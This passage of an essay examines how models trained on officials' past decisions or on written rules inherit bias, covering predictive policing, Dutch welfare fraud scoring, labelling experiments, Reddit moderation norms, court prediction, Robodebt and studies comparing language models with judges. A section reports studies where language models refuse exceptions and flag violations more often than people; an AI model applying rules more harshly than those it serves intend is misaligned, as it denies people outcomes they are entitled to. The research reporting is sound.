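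"Eventually" can mean a very long time. If records never expire, the count for the 11% area grows roughly as the other area's count to the power of 1.1, so the smaller count would have to grow about a thousandfold for the ratio between them to double. Larger differences in crime, or software that drops old records, can speed this up. In a simulation that used Oakland data and gradually dropped old records, one area ended up with all the patrols when it should have received 56.7% of them.

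Calls from residents help, because people can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. When the simulation gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the error shrank but didn't disappear. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of discovered crimes where patrols are more frequent. Suppose police go to A on 90 days and to B on 10, and find a crime on half their visits to each. They record 45 crimes in A and 5 in B. Keeping 10% of A's records and 90% of B's leaves 4.5 for each, which correctly shows equal crime rates.

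This correction brought the simulated patrols close to the right shares, and an agency could apply it without changing the prediction software. But it assumes that officers record crime at the true rate in the areas they visit. If they stop more people on weaker grounds in one area, the remaining records will still be biased, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction might then fail.

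### Welfare fraud in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Welfare investigators also choose whom to check, and two Dutch cities trained models on the results. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam scored welfare recipients for fraud risk and investigated those with the highest scores, according to *rotterdam risk score*. Journalists later obtained the model, its code and its training data, so they could rebuild the system and change one fact about a person at a time.

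The rebuilt model discriminated by ethnicity and gender, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's account of the investigation. The traits at issue included being a woman, a parent, young or not fluent in Dutch. Experts told Lighthouse Reports (2023), which led the investigation, that the model did little better than choosing people at random. Rotterdam paused the system in 2021 after outside auditors found that people couldn't tell whether it had flagged them. The city had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

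Amsterdam's Smart Check model used 15 facts about each welfare application to flag those that an employee should examine more closely. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model learned from historical data on which applications had needed further investigation. Whether an application needed investigation is at least partly an official's judgment, so Smart Check was closer to a model trained on officials' decisions than to one that predicts fraud.

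Early tests of Amsterdam's model showed ethnic bias, and the city corrected the model before trying it on real applications. The city also consulted academics and a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some biases remained in the live pilot, including one against women, and that the city abandoned the system. The direction of the gender bias may have changed, since The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog post and so a weaker source, says that the model at first unfairly targeted migrants and men.

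Amsterdam's experience suggests that balancing a model on old cases doesn't guarantee balance on new ones. Because it ran a pilot, the city found the problem before it adopted the system. Rotterdam used its model for about four years without such a test.

A last invented example shows why neither city could fully correct its model from past investigations alone. Two districts each have 1,000 welfare recipients, and 10% in each have been overpaid. Investigators check 400 people in the north, chosen no better than at random, and find 40 overpayments. In the south they check only the 100 people who look most suspicious and find 30. If the model's builder assumes that everyone else was paid correctly, the overpayment rates come out at 4% in the north and 3% in the south. If the builder counts only the people investigated, they come out at 10% and 30%. The first method ranks the north higher and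 the second ranks the south higher, although the true rates are equal.

The city could discover this with a random sample. If it checked 200 people chosen by lottery in each district, it would find about 20 overpayments in both, whatever its investigators believed about the south. But about 180 people in each district would face an investigation although they had done nothing wrong and nobody suspected them. Investigators would also need to apply the same standard of proof to everyone in the sample, since a lottery removes bias only from the choice of whom to check.

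## How judging a violation differs from matching the rule's wording

An agency that distrusts its officials' past decisions could try to keep prejudice and mood out of the verdict by collecting new labels. It could pay people to record only facts, such as whether a photo shows a large dog, and let a program work out whether those facts break a rule against large dogs. However, people who describe the dog give different answers from people who judge whether it breaks the rule.

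*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) reports the main experiment on this difference. The experiment is also relevant to rule-reading models, because a model that marks each condition in a policy as true or false and then combines the marks works the same way as the program.

### The same photo, described and judged

The researchers invented four codes, each banning three features, any one of which was enough for a violation. For each code they collected 2,000 photos or comments, and 20 people labelled each item in each of two conditions.

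One group answered yes-or-no questions about the three features and never saw the code. If a person marked any feature as present, the researchers counted that person as finding a violation. The other group read the code, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified the decision. The second group's decisions are normative labels, and the verdicts the researchers derived from the first group's answers are factual labels.

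The factual labels contained more violations than the other set under all four codes, even though both groups considered the same features.

| Code | Banned features | Extra violations in the factual labels (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Office or school clothing | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Less than 8 |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 |
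| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; badly groomed; aggressive appearance | 15 to 20 |
| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, religion and similar traits; threats; obscene language | Less than 8 |

In these averages, differences in opposite directions cancel out. Regardless of direction, the average gap ranged from about 10 points for clothing and comments to 20 for meals and dogs. The share of individual items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. That share was 63% among contentious meals, on which at least 20% of the describers disagreed with the rest.

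The evidence is much stronger for meals and dogs than for comments. If opinion on an item is evenly split, two groups of 20 people will differ by about 13 points on average through chance alone, so a 10-point gap that ignores direction shows little. A test at the usual 5% threshold can also flag up to 5% of items when there is no real difference, so chance could account for the 3.5% of comments flagged. But chance can't explain why the factual labels leaned consistently towards violation across 2,000 comments. The effect is probably real but small for a platform, whose posts resemble the comments more than the meals.

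### Why people judge more leniently than they describe

Balagopalan's team tested whether the people who judged violations gave different labels because they knew more about the context. "High skin exposure", for example, could mean one thing at an office and another at a party. The team gave a third group the descriptive questions along with some context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school. This group's labels still differed significantly from the direct judgments. The context made no significant difference to the descriptions of meals and dogs. For comments, it widened the gap, raising the share of items with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%.

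The researchers also asked some people whether an item complied with the code rather than whether it violated the code, which made no significant difference. It also didn't matter whether people gave their verdict before or after marking the features, which counts against the idea that they chose a verdict first and then marked the features to fit it.

The if-then step may explain part of the gap, because it combines mistakes about individual features. Someone who wrongly marks each of three absent features 10% of the time will find a violation in 27% of items that have none, since 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people marked 11 of the 12 features less often when judging than when describing.

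Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt. A wrong description harms nobody, while a wrong accusation might. Let *p* be a person's confidence that a dog is large, *a* the cost of a false accusation and *m* the cost of a missed violation. Accusing the owner makes sense when the expected cost of staying silent, *pm*, exceeds the expected cost of accusing, (1 − *p*)*a*. This happens when

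*p* > *a* / (*a* + *m*).

If a false accusation is as bad as a missed violation, the threshold for reporting a violation is being 50% sure. If a false accusation is twice as bad, the threshold rises to two thirds. Suppose 20 people look at one dog, and four are 40% sure that it is large, four are 55% sure, four 65%, four 75% and four 90%. The 16 who are more than 50% sure describe the dog as large. With the same beliefs about its size, only 8 report a violation of a rule against large dogs when they apply the two-thirds threshold.

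The experiment didn't measure how bad people thought each kind of mistake was, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, people's leniency depends on which mistake they think is worse. Reviewers who screen for child abuse material may think a missed violation is far worse than a false alarm, and the formula predicts that they would find more violations when asked to judge the material than when asked only to describe it. An agency would have to test its own officials to find out whether they are lenient or strict.

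It is also debatable whether leniency is a mistake. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should establish the facts first and then apply the rule, or reach a verdict and then justify it. They point out that juries usually report only a verdict and US Supreme Court justices vote before one of them writes the reasons. A defender of factual labels could argue that a rule against large dogs should cover every dog that a neutral observer would call large. That argument is good when a thermometer or a tape measure can settle the question, but weaker for a word like "large", because the observer is also making a judgment, using a threshold that nobody chose with enforcement in mind.

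### What models learn from each set of labels

The researchers trained small image and text models on each set of labels and tested them on new items with normative labels. Under every code, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more likely to report a violation where people saw none. Accuracy fell as much as it did from adding 20 to 40% random errors to the labels or removing 50 to 95% of the data. On comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model, but the results varied a lot between training runs.

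This test treats the normative labels as correct, which favours the models trained on them. That is fair if the aim is to reproduce people's verdicts, but the test can't show that those verdicts were right.

Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that developers routinely use factual labels for systems that judge people. Companies disclose so little that the researchers could name only a few examples, including tools that check clothing on construction sites, detect toxic comments and monitor online exams.

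The experiment has limits. The labellers were crowd workers in the US and Canada, without an official's training or responsibility for the result. The researchers chose items in which at least one banned feature was arguably present, so close calls were more common than in ordinary enforcement. The codes had no exceptions and did not make violations depend on intent. The models were small and are now old. A bigger model trained on the same factual labels would still learn to judge harshly, but a language model that reads the code may never be trained on such labels, so it needs a separate test.

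### Whether language models are harsher than people

People and language models differ most when deciding whether to bend a rule. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave ten scenarios to 303 people and 13 models. Each scenario stated a policy and a case that broke it by a larger or smaller amount. For example, 79% of people approved welfare benefits for a family earning one dollar over the limit, and 73% would refund a shirt that arrived torn, although the policy accepted only shirts in their original condition.

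The models usually refused, no matter how small the breach was. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people did in all 60 combinations of scenario and breach size. Google's models were the most flexible, but they still refused significantly more often than people in 48 of them. Telling models to reason from an ethical theory changed little.

But a person can agree that the family is over the limit and still want to pay the benefits. The study therefore shows that these models, from 2024 and 2025, tended not to use discretion, not that they found violations where people found none. The participants were also members of the public spending someone else's money, and DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might follow the policy more closely.

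Models and people look more alike when the question is whether someone broke the rule. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used rules such as a ban on dogs in a restaurant, meant to prevent noise. A well-behaved guide dog goes against the wording of this rule but not its purpose, and a squawking parrot does the reverse. Like people, models considered both wording and purpose, even in cases that the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended. In a follow-up with newer models, the median correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was 0.91.

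A model can judge more harshly than people even when its ratings correlate highly with theirs. If people's average ratings of three cases were 2, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale of agreement that someone broke the rule, and a model's were 4, 6 and 7, the correlation would be perfect, but the model would be harsher in every case. The models' answers also varied less than people's, so someone with a borderline case would have less chance of being cleared by luck.

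People's judgments also depend on how much time they have. In an earlier experiment that Nunes and colleagues built on, people relied more on the rule's words when they had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and more on its purpose when they had to answer within four seconds. A builder who wants a model to match human judgment therefore has to decide whether to match a hurried official or one with time to think.

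The test closest to real enforcement used posts from the social media platform Bluesky. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) judged 1,000 random posts themselves and found violations in 27. Models given only a short description of each banned category flagged far more posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions, such as allowing crude language that attacks nobody, roughly halved the number flagged.

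Even with the full policy, the models remained somewhat harsher than the researchers. The reported error rates imply that GPT-5.6 flagged about 50 of the 1,000 posts, including only about 16 of the 27 that the researchers flagged. Gemini 3.5 flagged about 33, including 18 of the 27. These counts are small, and researchers, not professional moderators, set the standard.

A smaller comparison also found language models stricter than people. In *The Culture Within* (2026), people and two models judged whether 65 responses fitted a documented cultural norm. People accepted 59% and the models about 49%, and when a model and a person disagreed, the model was stricter about 86% of the time. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) indirectly supports this, because its models endorsed more confrontational reactions to norm violations than people did.

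Together, these studies suggest that models tend to be stricter than people, especially when the policy is short, partly because the prompts left out exceptions. None of the studies repeats Balagopalan's design with a current language model by asking it to describe an item in one run and judge it in another.

### Unwritten norms in Reddit removals

Some exceptions and prohibitions exist only in practice and don't appear in the written rules. Reddit, a discussion site, is a good place to look for them because about half of its communities, called subreddits, have no written rules. Volunteer moderators run each subreddit.

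Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, recovered norms from 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 large subreddits removed between May 2016 and March 2017. The text of a removed comment disappears from the site, so the researchers saved comments as people posted them and checked a day later which had gone. They then worked in four steps:

1. They trained a classifier for each subreddit to distinguish its removed comments from comments that stayed up.
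2. They ran all 100 classifiers on all the removed comments, to estimate which subreddits would have removed each one.
3. They grouped subreddits whose classifiers agreed, and used software to sort the comments each group would remove into topics by their vocabulary.
4. Three researchers read ten comments from each topic and independently wrote down the norm that those comments seemed to break.

This produced 8 norms that apply almost everywhere on Reddit, 21 that groups of subreddits share and 15 that belong to single subreddits. The near-universal norms include bans on racist abuse and personal attacks, which any newcomer would expect. Other norms are harder to guess. Several subreddits remove comments that only say thank you, and moderators of r/AskReddit removed comments that cited Wikipedia to support an argument, although no written rule forbade it. A model given only r/AskReddit's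 written rules would leave the Wikipedia comments up.

The near-universal norms also include one against criticising moderators, which looks more like self-protection than a sensible custom.

Some of the supposed norms may not be norms. The classifiers were only moderately accurate, and the researchers saw neither the surrounding conversation nor the moderator's reason. For example, one supposed norm forbids excessive hedging, but hedged phrases are common in arguments, so moderators may have been removing arguments without objecting to the hedging.

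In *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) worked around missing reasons for removals by collecting replies in which moderators cited a rule by its number or exact words. This linked about 20,000 removed comments to specific rules. Moderators didn't enforce most of the written rules, and they enforced civility rules very differently from one subreddit to another. Some of the unenforced rules may be ones that nobody broke. The method can't discover unwritten norms, because it keeps only removals for which a moderator cited a written rule.

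The same sentence can be normal in one subreddit and a violation in another, even when both have a "be civil" rule. The best model that Park and colleagues trained took the conversation and the community into account, and it scored about 50% higher than models that ignored context.

Comments that moderators left up are much weaker evidence of what a community accepts. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), moderators removed only one in twenty comments that broke Reddit-wide norms in 2016, and one in ten in 2020. A decision-trained model that learned from every comment in 2016 would therefore predict about a 5% chance of removal for a typical violation. The log doesn't record whether moderators tolerated the other 95% or never saw them. Chandrasekharan and colleagues reduced this problem by training on equal numbers of removed and remaining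 comments, so a classifier can learn a norm even if moderators rarely enforce it.

### Whether tacit norms can be written down

A defender of written rules can answer that these norms are unwritten only for now. Once someone notices that moderators remove thank-you comments, the moderators can add that to the rules. Platforms already have long written policies. By Majumdar's count, Bluesky's has about 3,000 words and Meta's about 26,000.

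This answer is right for norms with definite content. The researchers who studied Reddit expressed the norm behind 68 of their 100 topics in a line or two. Writing a norm down also exposes it to criticism, and moderators who quietly remove complaints about themselves might not want to publish that rule. The other 32 topics don't prove that some norms are impossible to express. The researchers were outsiders without the surrounding conversations, some topics may have been noise, and a moderator might have explained others immediately.

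The benefit of the doubt is harder to write into a rule. The people in Balagopalan's experiment had the complete code, so their leniency didn't come from a missing clause. An agency could add "if in doubt, find no violation", but officials would still have to decide how much doubt is enough. The agency could set a number, such as two thirds, but the obvious way to find the right number is to study people's verdicts.

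New clauses are also unclear in some cases, as Hart's account of open texture predicts. For example, a ban on comments that only express thanks doesn't settle whether to allow a thank-you that includes a joke. *CoPE* (2025), which describes a model for applying content policies, notes that policy teams try to cover a growing number of edge cases and still have to tell reviewers when to pass a case to someone else.

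Even a clear addition to a rule may not change a model's decisions. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, studied reclaimed slurs, which the targeted group now uses with pride. Giving models explicit definitions changed how they justified their decisions more than it changed the decisions. This seems to conflict with the Bluesky result, where more detail halved the flagging. One likely reason is that a model can see from a post whether crude language attacks anyone, but whether a slur is friendly depends on who is speaking to whom, which the post may not reveal.

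The claim that a norm can be written down once noticed also assumes that somebody will be able to notice it. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* argues that volunteer moderators use their knowledge of the community to apply its rules, and that the community loses this expertise if a model takes over the work. Norms keep changing as members argue over new cases, but the model's prompt contains the rules as of its last edit. To notice new norms, a community would need its moderators to keep deciding some cases themselves.

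## Evidence from law: models of judgments and models of statutes

Lawyers and computer scientists have been modeling both judgments and statutes for decades. Research on predicting court rulings by computer goes back at least to the 1960s, and in 1986 a group in London turned a British statute into a program. Courts usually publish reasons for their rulings, so researchers can often see what a model of judges has missed, which is much harder to do with speeding tickets or removed comments.

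### Predicting a ruling from the text of a case

In the best-known early study, *Predicting Judicial Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues collected 584 judgments about torture, fair trials and private life. The court had found a violation in half of them. The researchers removed the verdicts, counted the short phrases in the remaining text and trained a classifier to give each phrase a weight.

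A classifier like this contains no legal rule. It calculates

score = *b* + *w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + …,

where *n*₁ is the number of times the first phrase appears, *w*₁ is its learned weight and *b* is a constant. A score above zero means a predicted violation. Suppose *b* is 0.1, "no medical treatment" has a weight of 0.8 and "the domestic courts examined" has a weight of −0.6. A text with the first phrase twice and the second once scores 0.1 + 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.1, so the classifier predicts a violation.

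The predictions were right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the court's account of the facts was the most useful part of the text. But the court publishes that account with its ruling, so the ruling may affect which facts it includes. Suppose a prisoner complains about a freezing cell. A court that finds a violation may describe the ice on the window, while a court that finds none may mention that guards offered a second blanket. The classifier can then learn to predict that prisoners will lose when the text mentions a second blanket. The prisoner's original application would have mentioned the ice whatever the court later decided. Florida's speeding ticket records had the same problem, because a recorded fact partly reflected the decision.

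Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols made this criticism in *Rethinking the Field of Automatic Prediction of Court Decisions* (2023). They distinguish forecasting, which uses only material available before the ruling, from sorting finished judgments by their results. Aletras's team sorted finished judgments, but an AI enforcer facing a new case has to forecast. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) surveyed more than 150 papers on judgment prediction and found that only about 7% actually predicted court decisions.

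Testing on later cases also lowers the scores. In an earlier study of the same court, Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020) reached an average accuracy of 75% when they mixed cases from all years. Accuracy fell to between 58% and 68% when they trained on older cases and tested on newer ones. They also trained a classifier on only the judges' surnames, and it was right 65% of the time.

The surname result is limited evidence that individual judges influence outcomes, because a surname can also reveal the country accused. The judge elected for that country normally sits on the case, and some countries lose more often than others. To isolate the judge's influence, researchers need courts that assign cases at random.

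### How much depends on the judge

US federal district courts assign cases at random. Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, studied 112,312 civil suits and 2,394 judges in these courts. To check that assignment was random, they tested whether each judge received the usual mix of case types, and found departures in only 0.7% of 18,355 comparisons.

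Plaintiffs won about 25% of the suits. Almost 40% of judges had plaintiff win rates further from that figure than chance would normally explain, on a test that would flag about 10% if judges were interchangeable. Mahari and Lera acknowledge that part of the spread comes from differences between regions and decades.

They then trained models to predict who won, using the judge's party, gender, workload, experience and past rate of rulings for plaintiffs. The models were 56 to 65% accurate, depending on the type of case, on test sets where guessing would score 50%. The models also used the date and region of each case, so the judge's traits account for only some of the improvement over guessing. Still, the judge's past rate was consistently among the most useful inputs.

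A second set of models used the precedents that judges cited in the first tenth of their cases. These models predicted later rulings about as well as the first set. For example, judges who cited *Celotex* and *Anderson* unusually often tended to rule against plaintiffs. These two 1986 Supreme Court rulings make it easier to end a suit before trial. For 6 to 8% of judges, the early citations predicted later rulings significantly better than chance across all their cases.

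Mahari and Lera suspect that these judges rely on personal leanings even in easy cases, but their sample makes this hard to establish. It contains only suits that produced a published opinion and a clear winner, and most disputes settle before that point. The remaining suits are probably harder than average, which leaves more room for a judge's philosophy.

Even so, the finding matters for anyone who trains a model on rulings. One judge in the data ruled for plaintiffs in 107 of 158 cases (68%), and another in 20 of 330 (6%). A model that pooled the two would learn a rate of 127 in 488, or 26%, which is almost exactly the national average but far from either judge's own rate. The second judge would also count for about twice as much as the first, only because that judge decided about twice as many cases.

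Deleting judges' names may not stop a model from linking outcomes to individual judges if the model is given their opinions, because the citations can reveal who wrote them. Including the names improves the predictions but makes them depend on who hears the case, which is indefensible in a system that issues rulings. France has banned algorithmic tools that predict or evaluate how judges behave.

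### Statutes written as programs

A program written from a statute can't pick up a judge's leanings from past rulings, because it doesn't use any. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Sergot, Sadri and colleagues translated a large part of a 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states if-then rules and the computer works out what follows. The Act's first rule, on people born in the United Kingdom after it came into force, becomes roughly

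citizen(*x*) ← born in UK(*x*) ∧ born after start(*x*) ∧ parent(*y*, *x*) ∧ [citizen(*y*) ∨ settled(*y*)].

In words, *x* is a citizen if *x* was born in the country after the start date and has a parent *y* who, at the time of the birth, was a citizen or settled there. The program can list the rules it used to reach each answer, and a lawyer can compare them with the Act.

Some of the Act's provisions are harder to translate. A newborn found abandoned in the country counts as meeting the conditions about birth and parents "unless the contrary is shown". The program has to treat the contrary as false until someone supplies evidence, then withdraw the conclusion if they do. For a phrase such as "good character", it can only prompt the user to say whether the person has one. The vague part of the decision therefore stays with an official, as Hart's account of unclear cases would suggest.

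Governments now call this kind of work "rules as code". France's OpenFisca, for instance, is an open-source program that calculates taxes and benefits. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes a programming language for writing code next to the passage of law that it implements, so that a lawyer and a programmer can check the two together. When its designers used it to encode French family benefits, they found a bug in the government's program. Such checking is worthwhile because an error in the code affects everyone the code applies to.

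### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm a program can do when it departs from the law. From 2015, the government compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't match and the recipient didn't supply payslips, the system divided the annual income evenly among the year's 26 fortnights and used the result to calculate a debt. But the law based entitlement on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

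Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The benefit is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

| | Calculated as the law requires | Calculated by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $600 | $150 |
| Benefit due for 13 fortnights | $7,800 | $1,950 |
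| Debt after receiving $7,800 | $0 | $5,850 |

This person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits have irregular earnings.

The British program also filled gaps with an assumption about abandoned babies, but Parliament had written that assumption into the Act. No Australian statute allowed officials to assume that people earned their income evenly. The annual tax records didn't contain the fact the law depended on, so the scheme replaced it with a guess and left recipients to disprove it, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

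Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation, and from 2017 tribunal members ruled against it in individual cases. The government didn't concede the point in court until November 2019. In 2021, the Federal Court found that the scheme had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

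Robodebt is better evidence for checking that a program contains the written rule than for the warning some people draw from it, that written rules shouldn't be automated. A lawyer who compared the averaging formula with the section on fortnightly income could have spotted the mismatch in minutes. The government's own lawyers did spot it, so publishing the code would have helped mainly by letting people outside the government see it too.

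### Language models that read the law

If a language model can apply the text of a statute, nobody needs to translate it into code. In 2020, Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme published a test of this ability, with short cases under nine sections of the US tax code. They wrote a Prolog program that solved every case, while the language models of the day did badly. By 2023, the same researchers had got GPT-3 to answer roughly 70% of the cases correctly. But it did poorly on statutes they had invented, which suggests it was partly recalling tax law from its training data instead of applying the sections it was given.

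Those scores are now out of date. In the two newest experiments, Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran gave models the same cases that other researchers had given to US federal judges.

The first experiment in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used an appeal based on a real war-crimes trial. A tribunal had convicted a general of helping an allied army that attacked civilians. The legal issue was whether his help had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. Half the participants received a precedent that did not require specific direction, which supported the conviction, and half received one that did, which supported reversing it. The general was either a Croat who regretted the violence and joined a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal.

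Spamann and Kloehn designed the experiment for judges in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016). They also surveyed law professors, who expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's character, but character mattered more to the 31 judges in the comparison. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 25 times on each of the four versions and compared its decisions with those of the judges and 91 law students. The table gives the share of decisions that upheld the conviction when the precedent supported it.

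| Defendant | GPT-4o | Law students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Unsympathetic | 96% | 92% | 100% |

GPT-4o and the students upheld the conviction almost regardless of whether the general was sympathetic. The judges upheld it 60 percentage points less often when he was.

The 31 judges were spread over four versions, so each figure for judges is based on about eight people. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so judges could ignore it without breaking a rule, and a judge could argue that remorse is evidence of what the general had intended. GPT-4o worked from its own summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment because the full texts exceeded its input limit. The judges had the full texts but only 55 minutes, and the trial judgment is over 150,000 words long.

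None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Posner and Saran conclude that training a model on published opinions would be unlikely to teach it to consider sympathy. A model trained on the verdicts and the facts of each case could still learn the pattern, because the verdicts did vary with the defendant. Two models trained on the same court's records could therefore disagree if one learned from the judges' stated reasons and the other from their verdicts.

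An earlier version of the paper, by Posner and Saran (2025), reports that no prompt made GPT-4o act like the human judges either. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that a language model drafted and the two researchers edited, GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

### A car accident and a damages cap

The second experiment in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses an ordinary dispute, because war-crimes appeals are rare. A woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and disfigurement at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

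A judge in Wyoming must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A judge in South Dakota must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the designers took to mean the state where both people lived. In every version, the accident happened in one of two states and both people lived in the other, so the two approaches always gave opposite answers. The experiment also varied which person was more sympathetic, making eight versions in all.

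Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide the case. The judges reached the designers' answer 52% of the time. GPT-5 received each version of the same materials 25 times and reached that answer in all 200 runs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while some older models did slightly worse than the judges. Sympathy had no significant effect on either GPT-5 or the judges.

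The judges' results differ greatly between versions.

| Court | Correct law | Judges correct, sympathetic plaintiff | Judges correct, sympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Nebraska, no cap | 100% | 75% |
| Wyoming | Kansas, cap | 33% | 100% |
| South Dakota | Nebraska, no cap | 54% | 75% |
| South Dakota | Kansas, cap | 18% | 33% |

The percentages in the paper imply that only 13 of the 61 judges received a Wyoming version, and that 10 of them followed the rule. In South Dakota, 22 of 48 gave the expected answer. The overall figure of 52% therefore mostly measures how judges handled South Dakota's vaguer test. Posner and Saran aren't certain that this test requires the law of the shared home state, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate uses of discretion. GPT-5's perfect score in South Dakota shows that it agreed with the designers every time, but not that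 every other answer was unlawful.

The judges also seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases but should have applied it in 46%, according to the designers' answers. The shortfall was 8 percentage points in Wyoming and 17 in South Dakota, as one would expect if judges avoid an unfair result where the law gives them room. Many US judges share this dislike, and 14 state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. Habit is another possible explanation. The experiment's designers say in a summary on a legal blog run by Lutzi (2023) and others that judges who were supposed to use the South Dakota test tended to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, the older American approach.

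### Whether strict application is better judging

Posner and Saran don't conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. Judges who depart from a rule for moral or practical reasons may help the law to develop and the public to accept it. If so, a model that never departs from rules could endanger the rule of law. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, but not what influences judges in practice.

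The comparison with students suggests but doesn't show that the judges' departures made their rulings better, because neither experiment measured whether the departures led to fairer results. Experience may teach judges when a rule produces injustice, but it may also teach them that they can do as they like and write conventional reasons afterwards.

The two experiments also found different kinds of departure from the written rules. Judges who avoid the damages cap act on a view about victims that they could state openly and apply to everyone. Judges who free a remorseful Croat but uphold the conviction of a defiant Serb on the same legal facts are responding to the defendant's personal characteristics. An agency might want an AI enforcer to learn the first habit, preferably after someone has written it down and defended it. The agency would struggle to defend the second, but a model trained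 on verdicts would learn both.

An official who issues fines also has less authority than an appeal judge to depart from a rule. A clerk who refuses to apply a cap that the legislature passed is overruling the legislature, and nobody will publish the clerk's reasons.

### Readings that change with the question

GPT-5's 200 verdicts were identical, but other studies suggest that how consistently models interpret law depends on the question. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing only the format of a question about the meaning of a legal text could lead a model to a completely different conclusion. The models' answers also correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. In a study that Posner and Saran cite, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked models which side should win in hypothetical disputes. They repeated each question word for word, with randomness set to its minimum,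 and some models still gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions.

Models can also differ in the legal philosophy their advice reflects. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked several models whether a company should break a contract when paying compensation would cost less than performing it. One model recommended a breach in 3.9% of cases and another in all of them. Telling the models to act as an attorney made some more likely to recommend a breach and others less likely. An agency that buys a model may therefore be choosing a legal philosophy without knowing it.

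These findings don't contradict the perfect score in the car-accident case. The model in that case received both sides' arguments and the full text of every authority they cited, and the designers had built the case to have one right answer. The unstable results come mostly from earlier models and from questions with less context or no agreed answer. Newer models are probably more consistent, but deciding whether a word covers a borderline case would remain hard even for a model that always gave the same answer.

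Judges have already put such questions to chatbots. One federal appeals judge asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the outcome of the case didn't depend on the answer. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman use that judge's experiments to argue that interface design affects how much judges rely on such answers. If a model would say yes 60% of the time, a judge who asks once sees a single confident answer and can't tell that the matter was close. Twenty answers to several wordings of the question would reveal the split, which the judge could treat as a reason to consult other sources.

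### An arbitrator trained on past awards

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, launched in November 2025 after training on past construction awards, applies both approaches to real disputes. McKinsey, which helped build it, describes its draft awards as "grounded in decades of case data and experience". The system does more than predict who will win. According to the American Arbitration Association's *MAICON 2025 Highlights*, several AI agents work through the parties' claims, the issues, the evidence and the applicable law.

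The association began with two-party construction disputes that the parties argue entirely on paper. These cases suit a model trained on decisions because the human arbitrators never met the parties or visited the building, so they saw little that the file leaves out. The food inspectors and bail judges, by contrast, often acted on things they never recorded. The objection to an unwritten standard is also weaker here, because both parties must opt in to the system.

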